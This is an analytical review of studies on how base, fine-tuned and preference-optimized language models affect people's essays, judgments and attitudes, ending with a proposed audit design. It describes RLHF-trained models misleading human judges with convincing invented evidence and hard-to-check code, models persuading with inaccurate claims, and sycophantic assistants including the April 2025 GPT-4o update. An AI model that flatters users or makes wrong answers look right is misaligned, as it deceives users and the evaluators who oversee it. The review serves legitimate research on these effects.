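A few examples in the prompt can make a base model behave much like an assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that without such examples, base models tend to repeat the question, invent more questions, add background or answer poorly. Their method puts general instructions and three sample exchanges before the user's question, without changing the model. With strong base models, it matched or beat some tuned versions in their evaluation.

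They also looked at why so little help was enough. They had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests, then checked at each step which tokens its base model would have ranked highest after the same text. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings.

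Tuning could still have a large influence on what users read. The base model was continuing the tuned model's words, which gave it a good start. A single token can also matter more than the hundred after it, for example if it turns "yes" into "no".

The examples could distort an audit of sycophancy. Lin and colleagues wrote examples that open by affirming the user's question, as popular assistants often do. A base model that imitates this style may seem more sycophantic than it would with blunt examples, and the audit would then underestimate the effect of tuning. Testing several sets of examples, some warm and some curt, would show how much the result depends on them.

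Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of fixed options, so the model didn't need to write a good reply. But this method works only for questions with a short list of answers, and even on those, OLMo 2's base model stopped choosing a letter in the second turn of the conversation.

Using the model after supervised fine-tuning as the baseline solves most of these practical problems, because that model already answers questions. It also matches the starting model in the formula. But a comparison with this baseline leaves out the changes from supervised fine-tuning, which were often the largest in the studies of open models.

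Open model families let researchers use both baselines and report the change at each stage. But the models in these studies are small, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and may not behave like the assistants most people use. Companies rarely release the earlier stages of those assistants, so outsiders usually can't make the same comparison.

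## What tuned models do to people's writing and judgment

People can edit, reject or disbelieve what a model offers, so comparing two models' outputs isn't enough to show how each affects people's writing and judgment. A few experiments have therefore given people a base or less tuned model in place of a more tuned one and recorded what they kept or believed. These are the closest counterparts to experiments that swap people's social media feeds. The two best known, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old, so they are best read as early results.

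### Three hundred essays

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 American writers to produce short opinion essays on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The order of the three settings was random. The writers completed 300 essays in total, ten on each topic in each setting.

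Writers pressed a key to see five possible continuations of their draft, and could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. This setup suits a base model, which can continue a text without example conversations.

To measure how alike the essays were, Padmakumar and He first had another language model summarize each one as a list of main points, about seven per essay. They then compared each list with the lists for the nine other essays on the same topic from the same setting:

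similarity of an essay = average of its overlap with each of the nine others

The overlap measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, the longest series shared by "students should learn to manage money" and "schools should teach students to manage money" has four words ("should to manage money"). In its usual form, the score is twice that number divided by the total number of words in both texts, which here is 8/13, or about 0.62. Identical texts score 1.

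| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points (shared words) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Similarity of main points (meaning) | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Suggestions accepted | – | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Text written by the model | – | 35.6% | 32.5% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than essays written with GPT-3 or without a model. Essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more or less alike than those written without a model. Greater use of InstructGPT can't explain this, because writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from each model, and InstructGPT wrote slightly less of the final text than GPT-3 did.

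The effect is modest. The shared-words score was 5% higher with InstructGPT than with GPT-3 and 8% higher than for writers working alone. Each set of 100 essays contained nearly 700 main points, so the InstructGPT essays had about 30 fewer distinct points than the GPT-3 essays.

The gap between the two models was much larger in their suggestions than in the essays. The five continuations that a writer saw at once had an average overlap of 0.20 when they came from InstructGPT and 0.11 when they came from GPT-3. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the essay scores, since they compare continuations of a single draft rather than different people's work. Still, comparing only the models' outputs could give the wrong idea of the effect on writers, who chose among the suggestions and wrote about two-thirds of the text themselves.

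### Whose words made the essays alike

InstructGPT could have made the essays more alike by supplying similar text or by changing what people wrote themselves. The writing software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He knew whether each character came from the writer or the model. They matched each main point to the essay sentence it most resembled. They credited the point to the model if the model had written more than half of that sentence, and otherwise to the writer.

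The points that writers contributed were about equally similar whichever model they used, but InstructGPT's points were more similar than GPT-3's. People's own five-word phrases were also distributed in much the same way in all three settings, while InstructGPT often repeated phrases that echoed the question, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports". The loss of variety therefore came mainly from text that the model wrote and people kept.

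Padmakumar and He see this as fairly good news because it suggests that people don't start to imitate the model. But the software can only show who typed a sentence, and someone might type out an idea that came from a suggestion they had rejected. Writers also decided which points to leave to the model. The experiment consisted of separate essays that took about 15 minutes each, so it couldn't show whether months of use would change how people write unaided.

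### How far the essay result goes

The results varied a lot by topic. The InstructGPT essays had the highest median similarity on seven of the ten topics. GPT-3 made a significant difference on five topics by the shared-words measure, so its small average effect may combine increases in similarity on some topics with decreases on others. That average effect is about a third as large as InstructGPT's, and a bigger study might have detected it.

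The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. They treat the 100 essays in each setting as independent, but the overlap between two essays counts toward both scores, and some writers wrote up to three essays in a setting.

Padmakumar and He also didn't establish that this InstructGPT model was built on the GPT-3 model they compared it with, so the two may have differed in pretraining as well as tuning. Even if they shared a base model, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference optimization. The participants were experienced writers who had to request at least five suggestions per essay. Students or people writing in a second language might rely on a model more, or differently.

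Later research on writing has mostly compared using AI with not using it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that online writing became more uniform in its complexity after ChatGPT's launch, and that human texts became more uniform when researchers had language models polish them. The first finding comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and neither finding isolates the effect of tuning. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares no AI, one general assistant and a pair of specialized ones. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varies the stage at which a person contributes to a text that AI otherwise writes.

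*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that current models' teaching materials were still 66% more repetitive than human work on one measure, even when researchers asked for variety. But nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with successive training stages of a current model. Open families such as OLMo 3 would allow a cleaner version, because all the stages come from a known base model.

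Readers' preferences, which developers use to train models, may contribute to some of this sameness. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between similar texts, one of which had more of the words that feedback tuning appears to promote. They preferred that version 52.4% of the time. The researchers call this highly significant, but their simplest test treats all 4,038 choices as independent. Figures from their other model, which allows for differences between people, imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is then only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so chance could explain it.

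### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference optimization makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. On two tasks, they compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference optimization. The "before" model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

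In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many to read properly in that time. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write tests and run the code. Each task used 250 questions. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered it.

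The researchers optimized the passage model in two ways. One used a general reward model trained on people's choices between chatbot responses, and the other used a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Change after preference optimization | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
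|---|---|---|---|
| Answers people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers people accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved more answers, but correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions answered wrongly, so it compares mistakes on the same questions. In the task-specific case, people choosing between two answers made the wrong judgment 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

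People tried at least as hard when judging the optimized model. They used the full three minutes on the passages with both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when judging the optimized model's programs. The optimized model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that people wrote.

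Wen and colleagues could see the problem only because they had both people's judgments and the correct answers for the same questions. If they had measured only correctness, they would have found almost no difference between the two versions, and if they had measured only approval, the optimized version would have seemed better.

### What the optimizer could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training may explain much of this result. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

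The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to make its answers sound correct.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the trained model and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to a newer Llama model that could fit the full passages, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, the trained model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore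 seems to explain most of the failure to improve, but the other changes also affected the result.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They maintain that the experiment illustrates unintended deception.

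The second part of this defense is partly convincing, because people who rate chatbot answers often can't verify them. But Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard practice, and a reader of their paper couldn't have known how little information the models were given. Their experiment is good evidence about optimization with no way to check answers against the truth, but we can't infer much from it about how often ordinary preference optimization makes answers misleading, or by how much.

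The dispute resembles the one over Facebook's emergency changes in 2020. The comparison between the two versions is still valid, since people did accept more wrong answers from the optimized model, but it is uncertain how well that optimizer represents others.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their failed replication also leaves open whether optimization makes a model's mistakes more convincing. That could happen even if the model is right more often. A rough calculation shows how accuracy and persuasiveness might combine. In the original experiment, the starting model got about 48 of every 100 passage questions wrong, and at a 46.7% acceptance rate people would accept about 22 of those errors. The optimized model got about 50 wrong, and at a 70.2% acceptance rate people would accept about 35. The model from the corrected training would get only 28 wrong, so people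 would accept about 20 errors even at the 70.2% rate.

The programming result is less damaged. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming experiment had only ten judges, so it needs its own replication.

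### Correct answers that people cannot check

Rewarding a model only for being correct doesn't ensure that people can judge its answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They gave paid contractors solutions the model produced at the start of training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct.

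The model got better at mathematics, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer, often solved the problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking would be most useful.

Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained their passage model with the correct answers as its reward. Its answers were correct more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. This model fooled them much less often than one trained on the flawed reward. Both experiments suggest that users don't automatically benefit when a model becomes more accurate, because they may distrust a correct answer or be unable to tell it from a wrong one.

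Kirchner and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding solutions that a much smaller model could recognize as correct. After several rounds, the model was considerably more accurate than at the start, and contractors judged its solutions about as well as they had before. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, so making solutions easy to check reduced the gain in accuracy.

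### From judging answers to acting on them

People in these experiments assessed answers that a model had already produced. Tuning can help a great deal when people instead use a model to make their own decisions. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 342 people take a quiz and let them consult a model on half of the questions. People answered 48% correctly with help from a base version of GPT-3 and 69% correctly with an instruction-tuned version, which also took fewer queries.

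The base model was at a disadvantage in the quiz because the software passed on people's questions without any instructions or examples. It did better in a separate chat experiment, where the prompt included sample dialogues. People judged 92% of its replies to be specific to what they had said, compared with 83% for the tuned model, and were equally willing to continue talking to either. Part of the quiz result may therefore reflect the difficulty of getting a base model to answer questions rather than the information it contains.

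People sometimes misjudged how much a model had helped them. On crosswords, they rated the tuned model most helpful, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, people did worse with either of the two instruction-tuned models in the study. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have found fluent, confident misinformation helpful.

Programming experiments have come close to comparing tuned models with untuned ones. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) introduced a system that logs which suggestions programmers accept, what they copy from a chat and whether their code works. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned 213 programmers to work without AI, with one of three autocomplete models or with a chat version of one of those models. The chat versions differed from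 the autocomplete models in both their tuning and how people used them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

A more recent experiment compared two tuning objectives instead of two training stages. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used preference optimization to make two shopping assistants from the same Llama 3 model. For one assistant, a larger language model playing the customer rated each conversation immediately. For the other, the larger model rated each conversation after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to use one of the assistants to shop for a product that met a given requirement.

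| | Tuned on immediate ratings | Tuned on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a choice was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. By this measure, the average customer of the first assistant would have done better to buy nothing. But both groups were about equally satisfied until they learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant.

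The shoppers chose from fixed questions and received responses generated in advance, so they had less room to probe a doubtful claim than in a real conversation. The human experiment also had no group using the original Llama 3 model. It shows that the choice of objective matters, but not how much tuning on immediate ratings added to the regret the first group would have felt with the original model.

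## What tuned models do to people's attitudes

Shoppers can eventually check whether a product has the feature they needed, but there is no such test for an opinion on immigration or on who was to blame for a quarrel, so researchers can measure only whether a conversation changes the opinion, in which direction and for how long. The largest experiments further optimize existing assistant models for persuasion. Smaller ones compare assistants that side with the user to different degrees. Very few studies have compared models from different stages of ordinary training, although OpenAI tested a newly tuned model against an older one on its own users in April 2025.

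### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model and rated it again. The model had instructions to move them toward a particular position, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Participants could leave after two turns and collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

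Conversations with the August 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points toward the position it argued for. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. By comparison, a week with fewer hostile posts on X made people about 2 points warmer toward the other party, though opinions on a single policy are probably easier to change than feelings about a party.

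The researchers trained models for persuasion in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the assistant generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. A feed ranks posts in a similar way, but by predicted engagement.

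| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | +1.6 | – |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Replies chosen by the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Replies chosen by the reward model (commercial models) | +0.6 | – |
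| Information about the user | +0.4 | – |
| Newer release of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Using the reward model to choose among replies raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies to the same prompt vary less.

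Hackenburg and colleagues use "base" for the versions without persuasion training, but these had already been tuned, unlike base models in the usual sense. The researchers had fine-tuned the open ones on 100,000 ordinary conversations, and the commercial ones were the versions that companies offer to customers. People in both groups therefore talked to a tuned assistant that was trying to persuade them. The difference between the groups measures the effect of adding persuasion training, not the effect of tuning as a whole on people's opinions.

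The last row of the table comes closer to that. The two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed only in OpenAI's tuning. Yet the gap in persuasion between them was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The experiment can't show which part of the tuning was responsible. Both releases were also instructed to persuade in every conversation, so the result concerns how well each can argue when asked to.

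### Facts, true and false

Of the eight strategies, giving people a lot of information worked best. It was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than that instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

An estimate of 0.3 points per extra claim accounts for little of the reward model's effect. Among the open models, the reward model raised the number of claims per conversation by 1.15, which would add about 0.35 points at that rate, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. Either the reward model was also selecting for something else, or the comparison between strategies gives a poor estimate of the effect of an extra claim.

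A language model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

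The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims may appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones. This is still a problem for an audit of beliefs, since people may change their minds partly on the basis of errors that the optimization didn't penalize.

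### Several stages of one model

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) took a small Llama model already tuned as an assistant and trained it first on conspiracy texts, then on persuasive arguments, and finally with preference optimization on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

The 835 participants, all Americans, read a text on each of ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. They rated their agreement immediately before and after each text. All the models' texts took account of the reader's age, politics and values.

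| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy texts | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then given preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments added 0.30 SD to the effect of the texts, and preference optimization added 0.03 SD. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much larger effect. With about 175 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.21 SD, so preference optimization could have added 0.24 SD, most of what supervised fine-tuning added.

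A direct comparison of the supervised stage with preference optimization is also inconclusive. The supervised stage added 0.069 more on the attitude scale, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.047 for this difference, so it is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. Dalmiere and colleagues also built the preference pairs from the arguments they had used in the supervised stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from preference optimization.

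No participants read texts by the original assistant, so the 0.30 SD figure is hard to interpret. Training on conspiracy websites might have made the model worse at arguing, in which case the next stage may only have restored that ability. The study was also not preregistered.

Hackenburg and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning did not significantly increase persuasion, but a reward model clearly did. Their open models could already converse well before any persuasion training, while Dalmiere's had just learned to imitate conspiracy blogs and probably had more to gain from good examples. Hackenburg's reward model was also trained on tens of thousands of conversations. The effect of a training stage seems to depend on the earlier stages and the data as much as on the method, as it did for sycophancy and political slant in the models' outputs.

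In the smaller study, GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did, even though it was instructed to persuade. The lack of conversation probably doesn't fully explain this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation moved people 2.9 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which implies that the message alone moved them by about 7 points. The models, issues and instructions all differed between the studies, and any of these differences could be the reason.

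### Assistants that take the user's side

A persuasive assistant moves users toward a position someone else chose, while a sycophantic one supports the position they already hold. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether movies are getting longer or it just seems that way. A chatbot is likely to agree that they are, and just as likely to agree with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

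A trial that compares only average opinions can miss a sycophantic assistant's effect on attitudes. Suppose half of the users rate a policy at 70 and the other half at 30. An assistant that argues for the policy might raise everyone by 5 points, which moves the average from 50 to 55. A sycophantic assistant might move the first half to 75 and the second half to 25. The average stays at 50, but the gap between the two halves grows from 40 points to 50.

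Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts instead of politics. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on an online forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of the writer's behavior or criticized it. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved of their behavior or criticized it. The approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

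| Approving minus critical version (scale of 1 to 7) | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

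The effects on judgment were still substantial for one conversation but much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about these and had already formed an opinion. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had used the approving version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In the second experiment, people who thought a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment no more.

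### Agreement compared with what?

Cheng's baseline was an assistant that told people they were wrong. The 1.03-point difference could come from approval making people more sure of themselves, from criticism making them less sure, or from both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral version of their assistant. Language models tend to agree with users, so the researchers had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply and then removed whatever validated the user in a second step. In their main trial, 1,364 Americans were to spend three weeks either without an assistant or discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Those with an assistant had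 twelve sessions.

People who used the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version did. Cheng didn't measure exactly the same outcomes, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that a good part of Cheng's effect may have come from the criticism.

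Even compared with the neutral baseline, sycophancy also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the assistant, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) over the three weeks. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent just as much time with others. Both results remained only narrowly significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers had registered the second as exploratory. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how favorably people compared themselves with the average person.

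Political opinions may react differently. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The first experiment included a control group that talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs, and another group that discussed gun control with GPT-4o as it normally behaves, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

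In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, and the others had instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic. The version with no special instructions is the most relevant for judging the products people already use, and the paper gives detailed results for it.

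| Version | Opinion changed in any way | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Very sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The percentages are shares of discussions. How often people changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between the versions, but the kinds of changes may have differed. With the objective version, opinions became stronger less often, and people moved further toward disagreeing with the proposals than they did with the default assistant. An assistant that pushes back would be expected to have these effects if most participants began by supporting the proposals. The fall in confidence was clearer in the direct comparison with the default version than in a test across all four versions, which just missed significance.

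The sycophantic versions, by contrast, had much the same results as the default, partly because the default was already sycophantic. On three sets of test questions, it took the user's side 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Adding flattery to the default is a poor way to find out what its existing sycophancy does. Comparing the default with the objective version is more useful, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed effects of 0.3 SD.

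### Do people prefer the version that influences them?

In most of these trials, people liked the sycophantic version better. Cheng's participants trusted it more and were more willing to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their assistants without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people were more likely than the rest to explain that it had understood them best, but no more likely to think it had given the most useful advice.

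Changing people's minds doesn't seem to be what makes them like an assistant. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, though it was the most likely to reduce their confidence. They liked the two sycophantic versions about as much as the default. Rathje's third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by giving some people one-sided facts and others only validation. Attitudes changed mainly because of the facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation.

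So a company that optimizes an assistant for approval would probably make it more validating, and changes in users' beliefs would depend on which facts came with the validation. Users may not notice the facts' influence, since Rathje's participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Users' opinions are therefore an unreliable test of whether an assistant is fair.

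### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned that approval can be misleading when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, made them angrier and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

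OpenAI tunes its models with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the problem may have appeared only when the changes were combined.

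Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People who tried the new version liked it. The company's automated tests of the model's behavior also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users.

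The test was limited because it measured almost the same thing that the training had optimized, not because of any apparent flaw in the randomization. A model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings should get more of them, so a good score confirmed that the optimization had worked but gave little information about its side effects. The test could not distinguish users who were pleased with a correct answer from users who were pleased to hear that a bad idea was brilliant. The immediate ratings in the shopping experiment had the same limitation.

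OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy in its launch process and to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good. Its account includes no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't judge how much users preferred the new version or whether the data contained a warning. OpenAI also doesn't describe measuring users' beliefs, so its account provides no evidence about whether the update changed them.

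### Persuasion on request and influence by default

These experiments answer two different questions about tuning. Write Y(model, instruction) for people's average score on some attitude after talking to a model with a given instruction. Then:

effect on request = Y(more tuned, told to persuade) − Y(less tuned, told to persuade)

effect by default = Y(more tuned, no instruction) − Y(less tuned, no instruction)

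The two GPT-4o releases in Hackenburg's study provide an estimate of how much tuning changes a model's ability to persuade on request. This matters to anyone worried about propagandists, because it shows how much optimization could help them. The effect a model has by default matters for the hundreds of millions of people who ask an assistant about their taxes or their marriage when nobody has told it to persuade them. A model could be much better at arguing on request and still have no effect by default if it seldom argues for anything, or it could have a large default effect without being good at arguing, simply by agreeing with everyone.

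None of these published trials measures how an assistant's default tuning affects people's attitudes. The sycophancy experiments changed an assistant's instructions or the replies people read, but didn't compare models from different stages of training. Their results show how a given amount of agreement affects people, but not how much of that agreement comes from tuning.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much tuning changes people's attitudes. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, tuning raised the rate of sycophantic advice by an average of 31 percentage points. Suppose that Cheng's approving model always sided with the user in the live chat and the critical one never did. If the effect is proportional, a 31-point rise would make people feel more in the right by 0.31 × 1.03, or about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The estimate would be higher if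 the two chat models differed less than that. But the advice score covers habits like validating feelings as well as approving of actions, and the 1.03-point difference includes the effect of criticism as well as approval, so the true figure could be far from 0.3.

OpenAI's A/B test had a more suitable design than any of these trials. It compared an earlier and a later version of the same product among ordinary users who brought their own questions, and nobody had told the model to persuade or flatter them. With a few survey questions about users' beliefs before and after, it could have estimated how tuning affects those beliefs in ordinary use.

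## How an audit of an assistant's influence on beliefs could be run

OpenAI's A/B test covered only one update. An audit of the whole tuning process would also need people who use earlier stages of the same model and people who use no assistant. The method is the same as in the feed experiments, but it needs more groups and access to models that companies usually don't release.

### Six groups

The auditor recruits adults who agree to use whichever tool they get for eight weeks. They answer a survey about their beliefs, and a computer then randomly assigns each of them to one of six groups.

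| Group | What people use |
|---|---|
| No assistant | Anything except AI assistants |
| Web search | A search engine with AI-written answers switched off |
| Base model | The base model, with sample exchanges in its prompt |
| Fine-tuned model | The same model after supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference-optimized model | The fine-tuned model after preference optimization |
| Product | The model as the company sells it, with its hidden instructions, filters, search and memory |

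The four groups with a model use the same app, which doesn't reveal which version of the model they have. Everyone answers the survey again after eight weeks, and once more a month later to show whether any effect lasts. Participants are paid for completing surveys, however little they use their tool, because users of the base model will probably lose patience first, and the comparison would suffer if they also left the study.

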